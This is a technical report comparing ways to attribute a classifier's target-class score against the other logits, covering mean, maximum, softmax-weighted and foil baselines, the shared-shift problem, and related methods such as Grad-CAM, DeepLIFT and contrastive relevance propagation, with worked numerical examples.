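# Attributing a class score against the other logits: mean, maximum and weighted baselines

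## Logits, softmax and what an attribution explains

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object. A neural network does this by computing a raw score for every class and picking the class with the highest score. An attribution method divides a score among the parts of the input to show which pixels, regions or words produced it. Most attribution methods explain the score of a single class. But the prediction depends on how that score compares with the scores of the other classes, so several groups of researchers explain the difference between the score of the class of interest and some aggregate of the rest. The aggregate can be the average of the other scores, the highest of them, an average weighted by probability, the score of one named alternative, or the scores of a group of similar classes. These choices can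 give different explanations of the same prediction.

### Logits and probabilities

The logit z_k is the raw score that a network gives class k. A network with K classes outputs K logits, and each can be any real number. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating every logit and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The sum in the softmax denominator runs over all K classes. Exponentiation preserves order, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the relation between any two classes as z_i − z_j = log(p_i / p_j). A logit alone therefore does not determine its class's probability. In a four-class network, a class with a logit of 5 has a probability of 0.98 if the other three logits are 0, and less than 0.02 if one of them is 9. For the same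 reason, adding the same amount to every logit (a shared shift) leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

With two classes, the softmax reduces to p_1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_1 − z_2))), so the difference z_1 − z_2 equals the log-odds of class 1, log(p_1 / (1 − p_1)). The word "logit" originally meant this quantity, which compares two classes. It came to mean the score of a single class only in networks with many outputs.

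### What attribution methods compute

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of numbers, each giving one input feature's contribution to the output. Features can be pixels, image regions, words or table columns. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) distinguishes feature attribution from data attribution, which scores training examples instead of parts of the input. The choice of output also matters for data attribution. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) compares the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with the gradient of the negative log-odds of the correct token in language models.

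Each of these methods needs a single number to explain, but a classifier produces K of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the field and organises it around five choices that define a method, including the reference input and the rule for removing features. Sarpong and Commey fix the function to be explained beforehand, in their notation, as the logit of one target class when a problem has many classes. This is the common convention, and contrasting the target class with other classes changes it.

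The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate it with a linear model, where a class score is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image a linear function approximates the class score, and its weights are the score's derivatives at that image. One backward pass computes them all. For the final map, Simonyan and colleagues discard the signs and, in a colour image, keep each pixel's largest magnitude across the colour channels.

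A gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution. A pixel with a large weight has a large gradient, but it adds nothing to a linear score if its value is zero. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpret the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature went to zero. The estimate is exact in a linear model but can be badly wrong in a deep network. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both the gradient and gradient times input assign x zero attribution, even though x alone produced the output.

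Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced for convolutional image networks, works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. The output of such a layer is a stack of small grids, the feature maps, and each map A^k responds to some kind of visual pattern. The method takes the gradient of the target logit with respect to every cell of every map, averages the gradients over each map to get one weight per map, and adds up the maps with those weights:

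α_k = average over the cells (i, j) of ∂z_t / ∂A^k_ij

heatmap = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, which software then enlarges to image size. The final ReLU sets negative cells to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues reason that these cells probably belong to other categories in the picture, and they found that the maps located objects less well without this step. Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, leave out the ReLU because negative regions carry information about the other classes. Grad-CAM remains standard teaching material, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents the same procedure, again starting from the target class's score.

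Three more methods recur in work on contrastive attribution.

- Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, passes the output score back one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what they fed into it, so that the total stays the same.
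- Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, multiplies the change in each feature between a reference input and the actual input by the average gradient along the straight line between the two.
- The Shapley value of a feature, which Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, take over from game theory, is a weighted average, across all subsets of the other features, of the change in output when the feature joins the subset.

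### The contrast score

Let t be the target class, the one whose score is to be explained, and let every other class be a competitor. The contrast score is

S_t = z_t − B(z_j for all j ≠ t)

where B is the contrast baseline, an aggregate of the competitors' logits. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, use exactly this construction: they leave the Grad-CAM procedure as it is and replace z_t with S_t as the quantity whose gradient it takes. The same substitution works in any method that accepts an arbitrary output.

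"Baseline" has a second meaning in this literature. Sundararajan and colleagues use the word for the reference input of integrated gradients, such as a black image, or an embedding of zeros in a text model. Chen and colleagues likewise speak of baseline samples, whose values stand in for absent features. This report calls such a point in input space a "reference input" to distinguish it from a contrast baseline, which is computed from the logits of the input being explained.

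Both can appear in one calculation. Integrated gradients have the property of completeness: the attributions add up to the output at the actual input x minus the output at the reference x'. Applied to a contrast score, they add up to

S_t(x) − S_t(x') = [z_t(x) − B(x)] − [z_t(x') − B(x')]

with one subtraction across classes and another across inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference whose score is close to zero, so that the attributions can pass for a division of the output itself. For a contrast score that advice means something slightly different: at the reference input, the target logit should be level with the aggregate of its competitors. A black image does not guarantee this, since a network may well give some classes higher logits than others on a black image.

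### Linearity

Much of what follows depends on one property. An attribution method φ is linear in the output if, for any two outputs f and g and any constants a and b,

φ(a f + b g) = a φ(f) + b φ(g)

The attribution of a difference is therefore the difference of the attributions: φ(z_t − z_j) = φ(z_t) − φ(z_j). More generally, if the contrast baseline is a weighted sum of competitor logits with constant weights w_j, then φ(S_t) = φ(z_t) − Σ w_j φ(z_j). Someone who has one attribution per class can compute every such contrast by arithmetic. Alternatively, they can combine the logits first and run the method once.

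The gradient is linear because differentiation is, and gradient times input stays linear because it multiplies the gradient by the same feature values for every class. Shapley values are weighted sums of model outputs, so they are linear as long as the procedure fills in absent features the same way for every class. Integrated gradients is a path method, meaning that it accumulates gradients along a path from reference to input, and Sundararajan and colleagues include linearity among the axioms they use to single out path methods. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives new characterisations that still include linearity as an axiom, both for path methods in general and for integrated gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation, in its basic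 form, is linear wherever it equals gradient times input, which Shrikumar and colleagues show for piecewise-linear activations when bias terms are included. Wang and Wang prove a related result for linear back-propagation rules, that forming the contrast at any layer and passing it back gives the same answer as passing each class back separately and forming the contrast at the end.

In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) use this property by applying integrated gradients to the logit of a target class minus the logit of one alternative. They attribute the difference to ten visual concepts extracted algorithmically from the network's activations, then split each concept's score into the parts that come from the target logit and the alternative logit. For beagle against English foxhound, a pair that their network often confuses, several important concepts had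 large effects on both logits that partly cancelled in the difference. Visser and colleagues interpret these concepts as evidence for a hound, or for a dog, which the two breeds share. For beagle against Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses less, more of the concepts raised the beagle logit while barely changing the ridgeback logit.

The subtraction has to come before any step that clips values or discards signs, such as the final ReLU of Grad-CAM or the absolute values in the maps of Simonyan and colleagues, because those steps are not linear. Suppose a cell of the heatmap has the value −1 for the target and −3 for a competitor. Subtracting first gives 2, which favours the target, but clipping first turns both values into 0 and the difference is lost.

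Some baselines B, such as the maximum of the competing logits, are not weighted sums with constant weights. At a single input x, the chain rule gives the gradient of B as Σ (∂B/∂z_j) ∇z_j, a weighted sum of the competitors' gradients. The weights can therefore be treated as constant for a method that evaluates the network only at x, except where competitors tie for the maximum. Integrated gradients and Shapley values also evaluate the network at other inputs, where a different competitor may be highest, so their attribution of the maximum may differ from their attribution of the competitor that is highest at x.

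### A four-class example

A small example lets us compare the baselines by hand. A classifier distinguishes four kinds of animal, A, B, C and D, using three features of a picture: the body, the head and the background. Each logit is the sum of the three features' contributions to it, and A is the target class.

| Class | Body | Head | Background | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (target) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0.662 |
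| B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.244 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.090 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.004 |

The softmax gives the probabilities. The exponentials of the logits are 148.4, 54.6, 20.1 and 1.0, which sum to 224.1, so p_A = 148.4 / 224.1, or about 0.66.

Let each feature equal 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let the model be linear without constant terms. The gradient of each logit is then the corresponding row of the table. Gradient times input gives the same row, and so do integrated gradients and Shapley values if the reference is a picture with all three features absent. Because the methods agree here, any change in the attributions when B changes comes only from the contrast baseline. Subtracting D's row from A's gives 3 for the body, 3 for the head and −1 for the background. As expected from linearity, these add up to 5, the difference between the two logits.

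An attribution of A's logit alone ranks the body first, with 3 of the 5 points, and the head second, with 2. But the body also contributes 3 points to B, the closest competitor. Without the body, A's logit falls to 2 and B's to 1. The gap is still 1, so A is still e (about 2.7) times as probable as B. The body does separate A from C and D, because it doesn't affect their logits. Whether the body should rank first therefore depends on which competitors count, and that can't be determined from A's logit alone. Wang and Wang show a similar overlap in a trained network, which gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for the correct species. The Grad-CAM heatmaps for both classes highlighted the bird.

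The example also shows a mistake in the argument for DiffGradCAM. Probabilities sum to one, so their gradients must sum to zero. For the body, the gradients of the four probabilities are 0.187, 0.069, −0.244 and −0.012. Piland and colleagues incorrectly apply this property to logits, stating that the gradient of the true class's logit equals minus the sum of the gradients of the others. The sum of the logits is not fixed, so their gradients need not cancel. The body's gradients on the logits are 3, 3, 0 and 0, so the competitors' gradients sum to 3, not −3 as claimed. The definition of the contrast score does not depend on this claim.

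### The options for the baseline

Piland and colleagues compare the mean, the maximum and the log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum computed as the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. They divide the sum by K − 1 inside the logarithm, which lowers B by a constant without changing its gradient. Wang and Wang compare the mean and the maximum with a weighted contrast that weights competitor j by its softmax share among the competitors, α_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_(k≠t) exp(z_k). Visser and colleagues subtract the logit of a foil, one competitor chosen for the comparison. In the table, f is the foil and G is a group of classes similar to the target.

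| Contrast baseline | B |
|---|---|
| None (target logit alone) | 0 |
| Mean | Σ_(j≠t) z_j / (K − 1) |
| Maximum | max_(j≠t) z_j |
| Foil | z_f |
| Softmax-weighted | Σ_(j≠t) α_j z_j, with the weights α_j held constant |
| Log-sum-exp | log Σ_(j≠t) exp(z_j) |
| Group | an aggregate of z_j over the classes in G, for example their mean |

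## Explaining the target logit on its own

The simplest contrast baseline is zero, which leaves the target logit as the quantity to explain. Cai (2025) notes in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* that Grad-CAM and most related heatmap methods use this baseline by default.

### The case for the raw logit

Simonyan and colleagues gave an early reason for preferring logits to probabilities. They generated a synthetic picture of each class by starting from an all-zero image and changing its pixels to raise the class score. They maximised the logit because an image can also reach a high probability by lowering the scores of the other classes. Attributions of a contrast likewise give credit for lowering the other logits. In the four-class example, the head gets 3 points when D is the alternative, because it adds 2 points to A and takes 1 from D. Someone who wants to know what in the picture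 resembles A has no reason to count the point from D.

A raw logit also doesn't depend on the list of alternatives. If an engineer adds a fifth animal to the classifier without changing the existing weights, A's logit and its attribution stay the same, while the mean or maximum of the competitors may change. The logit's gradient also doesn't fade when the model is nearly certain, whereas the probability's does. For this reason Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, accept logits for Grad-CAM, although they generally prefer probabilities.

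For some models, explaining a single logit is enough. A binary classifier may have only one output, the log-odds, which already compares the two classes. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, call the heatmaps of such a network intrinsically contrastive. A single logit is also enough in a classifier that gives each label its own log-odds, because its labels don't compete.

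Raw logits are also good at locating objects. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by drawing a box around the largest connected region where the heatmap exceeded 15% of its maximum. For the top prediction of the VGG-16 network, Grad-CAM had a localisation error of 56.5%, against 61.1% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. Contrastive marginal winning probability, an earlier method with a built-in contrast, had an error of 70.9%. All three figures include the 30.4% of images that the network misclassified. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contrast. But Wang and Wang, who argue for contrasts, also conclude that logit-based explanations localise better, and they recommend choosing between logit-based and contrastive explanations according to purpose.

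We would expect this because locating an animal means finding all of it, including the parts it shares with other animals. In the four-class example, the body adds 3 points to both A and B, so contrasting A with B gives the body no attribution, and a box based on that contrast would contain only the head.

The advantage is less clear when a picture contains two objects. *Score-CAM* (2019) introduced a method that weights each feature map by the score the network gives the image when masked with that map. In a picture of a dog and a cat, the map for "cat" covered both animals when the weights were logits, but only the cat when they were probabilities. Cai found the same with Grad-CAM on an 18-layer network, where the logit-based map for "tiger cat" also highlighted a boxer dog. But Selvaraju and colleagues show a cat and a dog that logit-based Grad-CAM separates well. These individual pictures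 don't establish how often the problem occurs.

A heatmap can also localise an object well without explaining the prediction. If a classifier recognises a seabird by the water behind it, a heatmap that outlines the bird shows where the bird is but not the reason for the prediction. For this reason, Cai does not use localisation scores to evaluate heatmaps.

### The shared-shift objection

The main objection to the raw logit is that a model's predictions do not determine it. A shared shift leaves the probabilities unchanged even if its size varies with the input. Let g be any function of the input x, and define a second network by

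z̃_k(x) = z_k(x) + g(x) for every class k

Its probabilities are

p̃_k = exp(z_k + g) / Σ_j exp(z_j + g) = exp(g) exp(z_k) / [exp(g) Σ_j exp(z_j)] = p_k

The two networks therefore agree on every input. They also have the same cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. But their logits have different gradients:

∇z̃_k = ∇z_k + ∇g

Adding the same function g of the input to every logit adds the same term, ∇g, to every class's gradient. For any function h of the input, choosing g = h − z_t turns the target logit z_t into h without changing any prediction. Any attribution method φ that is linear in the output has the same problem, because its attributions gain the extra term φ(g).

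Shared shifts are also the only freedom of this kind. Taking the logarithm of the softmax and rearranging gives

z_t = log p_t + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all classes, including the target. The predictions fix the first term. The second, the log-normaliser, is the same for every class and absorbs any shift. Two networks with identical probabilities can therefore differ only in this second term.

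Suppose that every class in the four-class example gets 4 extra points from the background:

| Class | Body | Head | Background | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (target) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0.662 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0.244 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.090 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 5 | 4 | 0.004 |

The probabilities are the same as before. The attribution of A's logit has changed from (3, 2, 0) to (3, 2, 4), so the background now contributes the most, where before it contributed nothing. The contrast with B is (0, 2, −1) in both networks, and every other contrast is also unchanged. Deleting the background leaves logits of 5, 3, 3 and −1 in both networks and raises A's probability from 0.662 to 0.785. The background was therefore evidence against A relative to its competitors, even in the network where it contributed most to A's logit. Wang and Wang make the same argument for linear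 models in general by adding a constant to one feature's weight for every class.

Setpal and Liu extend the argument to whole heatmaps. They work with HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradients and feature maps cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first. When the last layer is linear and has no constant term, the cells of a class's map add up to its logit. Setpal and Liu prove that adding any grid of numbers M to every class's map leaves the probabilities unchanged. For maps of 7 by 7 cells, M contains 49 numbers that can be chosen freely. This is a problem when heatmaps are used during training, for example to penalise a network for relying on the background. Training could reduce the penalty by adding the same M to every class's map, while the predictions depended on the background as much as before. Setpal and Liu therefore apply their penalty to differences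 between the maps of two classes, where M cancels.

### Why logit gradients look sensible

In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) used the shared shift to ask why the gradients of ordinary networks highlight recognisable objects if the gradient of a logit can be anything.

Srinivas and Fleuret interpret the logits as a model of the images, with exp(z_k(x)) proportional to the joint probability of image x and class k. The softmax then follows from Bayes' rule, and the gradient of z_k is the gradient of the log-density of images of class k. On this reading, the log-normaliser is the log-density of the image regardless of class, up to a constant. An attribution of the raw logit therefore mixes what makes the image class k rather than another class with what makes it a typical image regardless of class. They suggest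 that gradients look sensible when the implied density resembles the real distribution of images.

To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was an ordinary network. The second had a penalty that pulled the implied density towards the data (score matching), the third had one that pushed it away, and the fourth had one on large gradients. They first checked the densities by generating images that maximised each class's logit and testing whether a separately trained classifier could recognise them.

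| Network | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Density pulled towards the data | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Density pushed away | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

Srinivas and Fleuret then replaced the pixels that each network's logit gradients ranked least important with the image's mean value. If the ranking is good, accuracy should hardly fall. The second and fourth networks did best and the third did worst, as the hypothesis predicts. Some networks may tolerate missing pixels better than others, so they also used all four sets of gradients to choose pixels for the ordinary network. Gradients from the second and fourth networks identified its unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did.

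That last result is a problem for explaining the raw logit through its gradients, since a network's own gradients should be the best guide to its behaviour. It fits the idea that logit gradients partly describe images in general. But the penalties also changed the networks' accuracy, and therefore their predictions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the shared part. It also doesn't compare a logit with a contrast in the same network. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret models. If that can't be avoided, they recommend using only networks trained with one of the two helpful penalties. The proof supports their advice against logit gradients more directly than the experiments do.

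### A network altered by hand

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built a network with a large shared shift. They started from VGG19, a standard image classifier, and took the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer. They added these up across all channels, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit:

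g = 10 Σ_k A^k_00

The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original for every image, but its logit-based Grad-CAM maps highlighted the upper left corner. This happened in one photograph for both the soccer ball and maze targets, and in another for the dog target. Maps based on the probabilities were the same as in the original network.

This alteration requires no training, whereas earlier work fine-tuned networks to produce misleading heatmaps. Further training wouldn't remove it, because the derivative of the loss with respect to a shared shift is the sum of p_k minus the sum of the target probabilities, which is 1 − 1 = 0. Lerma and Lucas warn that anyone with access to a model repository could make such a change, and that users would find it hard to notice because the outputs stay the same.

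Whether the corner heatmap is wrong depends on what counts as the network's output. The corner does raise the soccer-ball logit in the altered network, so the heatmap describes that logit correctly. Lerma and Lucas argue in their other paper that the probabilities are the intended output, because training compares them, rather than the logits, with the correct labels. This seems right for someone asking why the network answered "soccer ball", because the corner raises every class's logit by the same amount and so leaves the probabilities unchanged.

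### Shared shifts in trained networks

The proof and the altered network show that large shared shifts are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them. For image classifiers, indirect evidence suggests that it doesn't. Wang and Wang found that subtracting the mean of the other classes left Grad-CAM maps almost unchanged, and Piland and colleagues also report a close match on ordinary networks. A large shift that varied across the image would have made the two kinds of map differ, because subtracting the mean removes it. Plain gradient descent also doesn't tend to create such a shift, because the loss doesn't depend on it.

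Language models, by contrast, choose the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, each with its own logit. Kim (2026) measured the average logit across the vocabulary in seven publicly available models in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*. For each model, the table gives the size that this average exceeded for only 1% of tokens in a standard text collection, and the perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text.

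| Model | Size of the average logit (99th percentile) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 99.9 | 65.01 |
| GPT-2 | 263.9 | 42.58 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 273.9 | 29.56 |
| GPT-2 Large | 8.5 | 25.43 |
| Pythia-160M | 756.7 | 41.68 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.8 | 24.81 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.7 | 17.42 |

Subtracting the average logit from every logit brought the average close to zero and left each model's perplexity the same to two decimal places. Nobody had altered these models beforehand, so large shared shifts do occur in practice, though not in every model. Their effect on attributions is less certain. The average logit is the product of the model's final hidden state and its average output vector, so it can vary with the text and have its own gradient. But Kim measured the size of the average, and a large shift that barely changed from one text to another would have little effect on the gradients.

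*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) reports such shifts developing during training. In language models of 16 to 221 million parameters, the average logit diverged at high learning rates. Drawing on earlier work, the paper attributes the drift in the output vectors that causes this to Adam, a widely used optimiser. Subtracting the average output vector from each output vector after every training step kept the average logit at zero without changing the probabilities or the loss.

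Some developers also limit the shift with z-loss, a penalty on the square of the log-normaliser. Kim names PaLM, a Google language model, as an example. If the log-normaliser is close to zero, the target logit is close to log p_t, which the predictions determine. The raw logit is then less arbitrary, although the log-normaliser can be small and still have a large gradient.

### Baselines that remove the shift

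Adding the same amount c to every logit leaves a contrast score unchanged if its baseline B also rises by c, because c cancels when B is subtracted from the target logit. This cancellation happens separately at every input, so shared shifts also don't affect attributions from methods that evaluate the network at several inputs, such as integrated gradients.

The mean, the maximum and a single foil all meet this condition because each rises by c when c is added to every logit. The softmax-weighted baseline does too, because its weights add up to 1 and the shift leaves them unchanged. The log-sum-exp meets it because log Σ exp(z_j + c) = c + log Σ exp(z_j), and a group of similar classes meets it if their logits are combined using, for example, a mean. The plain sum of the competitors' logits would fail, since it rises by (K − 1)c. Probabilities, log-probabilities and log-odds don't change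 under the shift, even without a baseline.

Gradients can still be unreliable after the shift is removed. Srinivas and Fleuret note that adding a small, rapid ripple such as ε sin(mx) to the loss changes its value by at most ε but can change its gradient by as much as εm. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, that is a change of up to 10. A ripple in one logit would disturb a contrast in the same way, though unlike a shared shift, it would also change the predictions slightly.

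Cai's ReST score, z_t + log p_t, deliberately includes the raw logit to prevent the heatmap from fading when the model is very confident. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves log p_t unchanged but changes z_t, so the score changes too. In the four-class example, adding 4 points to every class's background raises the background's ReST attribution from −0.25 to 3.75.

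## Subtracting the mean of the other logits

The mean contrast subtracts the average of the competitors' logits from the target logit:

M_t = z_t − Σ_(j≠t) z_j / (K − 1)

The target logit minus the mean of the other logits equals the average of the K − 1 differences z_t − z_j, each of which is log(p_t / p_j). Every other class has the same weight, however unlikely it is.

### Three identities

Some authors average over all K classes, including the target. This changes only the scale. If z̄ is the average of all K logits, the competitors' logits sum to K z̄ − z_t, and

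M_t = z_t − (K z̄ − z_t) / (K − 1) = K/(K − 1) × (z_t − z̄)

The factor K/(K − 1) is 1.33 with four classes and 1.001 with a thousand. Rescaling a heatmap to run from 0 to 1 removes this factor.

The mean contrasts of all the classes sum to zero because deviations from an average sum to zero. Under a linear attribution method, each feature's attributions to these contrasts also sum to zero across classes, so a feature that contributes positively to some classes' contrasts contributes negatively to others'.

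The centred logit z_k − z̄ also depends only on the probabilities. Since log p_k is z_k minus the log-normaliser, which is the same for every class, subtracting the average log-probability gives

z_k − z̄ = log p_k − Σ_j log p_j / K

Statisticians call the right-hand side the centred log-ratio of the probabilities. It is the logarithm of the ratio of p_k to the geometric mean of all K probabilities.

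In the four-class example, the average contributions for the three classes other than A are 1 for the body and 0.67 each for the head and background. Subtracting these averages from A's row gives (2, 1.33, −0.67). The table shows the mean contrast for every class.

| Class | Body | Head | Background | Mean contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (target) | 2 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 2.67 |
| B | 2 | −1.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
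| C | −2 | 2.67 | −0.67 | 0 |
| D | −2 | −2.67 | 0.67 | −4 |

The body still ranks first for A because it separates A from C and D, even though it doesn't separate A from B. This ranking is defensible because, without the body, A's logit falls to 2 and C, with a logit of 3, becomes the prediction.

Equal weights are harder to defend when some classes are very unlikely. Suppose the classifier has a fifth class, E, to which the body contributes −10 and the other features nothing. E's probability is about 0.0000002, so A's probability stays at 0.662, but the body's share of A's mean contrast rises from 2 to 4.75. Deleting the body would lower A's probability to 0.230 with E and 0.237 without it, so adding E barely changes the body's effect on A's probability.

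### DeepLIFT's adjustment for softmax

In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) subtract the mean in DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, then passes the difference in the output back to the input features. They prefer to explain logits rather than probabilities because a probability can't rise above 1. Suppose an output is the sigmoid of x_1 + x_2 and both features are 0 in the reference input. If x_1 is 100 and x_2 is 0, x_1 gets a contribution of 0.5. If both are 100, each gets 0.25, although x_1 adds as much to the logit as before.

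Logits, however, lack the softmax's normalisation across classes. To compensate, DeepLIFT subtracts a feature's average contribution to all classes from its contribution to each one. Shrikumar and colleagues made the same correction to the last layer's weights in their 2016 paper, subtracting the average weight across classes. A neuron that feeds every class equally then scores zero. With a linear last layer, both versions give the same scores.

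Up to scale, the mean contrast is the raw logit of an equivalent network whose logits average zero. The version that changes the weights produces this network by subtracting the column averages from every row, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the four-class example, the column averages are (1.5, 1, 0.5), and A's row becomes (1.5, 1, −0.5), which is the mean contrast divided by 4/3.

Shrikumar and colleagues justify subtracting the mean with the shared-shift argument, which would equally support subtracting the highest logit or a foil's logit. Their experiment on handwritten digits doesn't show which to subtract either. To turn one digit into another, they erased the pixels with the largest difference between the attributions for the two digits. The mean across classes cancels in that difference, so the experiment would have given the same result without the subtraction.

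### Contrastive relevance propagation

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, started from a problem with layer-wise relevance propagation. In three standard image networks, its maps for the three most probable classes looked almost identical, and so did a map for ten classes chosen at random from the top hundred. They attribute this to the parts of the network that all classes share. Relevance can only flow through active neurons and the positions selected by max pooling, and these are the same whichever class it starts from.

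Their method, contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation, has four steps:

1. Propagate the target logit z_t back to the pixels, which gives a map R.
2. Divide the same amount, z_t, equally among the K − 1 other classes.
3. Propagate those shares back together, which gives a second map, R_dual.
4. Subtract R_dual from R and set negative values to zero.

Wang and Wang cite this as an example of mean contrast, but it differs in one respect. Let r_k be the map that results when class k starts with a score of 1. Relevance is proportional to the starting score, so

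- contrastive relevance propagation computes z_t r_t − Σ_(j≠t) z_t r_j / (K − 1), and then clips it;
- a mean contrast would compute z_t r_t − Σ_(j≠t) z_j r_j / (K − 1).

Each competing class starts with a share of the target's score instead of its own logit, so the method compares the location of each class's evidence but not its amount. The two maps have the same total, so their difference sums to zero before clipping.

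In every layer but the first, Gu and colleagues divide relevance in proportion to positive contributions only. In the four-class example, this rule sends 60% of A's relevance to the body and 40% to the head. The competitors' relevance averages 25% body, 33% head and 42% background. Multiplying the differences by A's logit of 5 gives (1.75, 0.33, −2.08), and clipping leaves (1.75, 0.33, 0). The head has lost most of the score it had in the mean contrast, which was (2, 1.33, −0.67).

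Because the method uses proportions, its result also changes when every class score shifts by the same amount. When the background adds 4 points to every class, the contrastive relevance changes to (1.88, 0.71, 0).

In pictures containing both zebras and elephants, ordinary relevance propagation highlighted both animals whichever class it was explaining, while the contrastive version highlighted the right one. Gu and colleagues then ran two tests on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In the first, they kept only the strongest part of each map and checked whether it fell inside the box around the object. The contrastive maps did much better than the ordinary maps. In the second, they replaced a patch of 9 by 9 pixels around each map's highest point with average pixel values and measured how far the activation of the correct class fell.

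| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive relevance propagation | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The contrast helped clearly in AlexNet but only slightly in VGG-16, where guided backpropagation, a gradient method without a contrast, did even better. The test is also weak evidence of how well a method distinguishes classes. It measures only the correct class, so a patch that supports every class equally would score well.

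Gu and colleagues also tried replacing the competitors with a copy of the target class whose last-layer weights have the opposite sign. This version performed about as well in VGG-16, and it can also explain a hidden neuron, which has no natural competitors. They acknowledge that similar classes still get similar maps. We would expect this with equal weights, because the closest competitor among a thousand classes makes up only 1/999 of the average.

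### Why the mean often changes little

The way image classifiers learn offers an explanation for why subtracting the mean leaves their Grad-CAM maps almost unchanged.

The last layer of a classifier usually computes each logit as z_k = w_k · h + b_k, where h is the vector of activations from the layer below, w_k is the weight vector of class k and b_k is a constant. For one training example, let y_k be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradients of the cross-entropy loss are

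∂loss/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

∂loss/∂w_k = (p_k − y_k) h

The p_k and the y_k each sum to 1, so the gradients on the weight vectors sum to zero across classes. Plain gradient descent moves each weight vector by the same multiple of its gradient, so a step can change every w_k but not their sum. The same holds for the constants b_k.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derive this in *Neural Mechanics* as one of several conservation laws that follow from symmetries of the loss. The symmetry here is that adding the same vector to every w_k leaves the loss unchanged. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that a softmax layer with m inputs has exactly m independent laws of this kind, one for each component of the summed weight vector.

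Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The gradient of the loss doesn't change the sum, so weight decay shrinks it exponentially. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay constant of 0.0001, each step multiplies the sum by 0.99999, leaving 37% of it after 100,000 steps. Kunin and colleagues tested this prediction by training VGG-16 for 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The sums followed the predicted curves almost exactly. They also behaved as predicted with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and oscillated when the momentum was very high.

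The sum also starts small. If the initial weights are random with an average of zero, the average of K weight vectors is only about 1/√K as long as a single one, or 3% for a thousand classes. So the average logit, w̄ · h + b̄, should stay close to zero for every image. If it is exactly zero, then

M_t = K/(K − 1) × z_t

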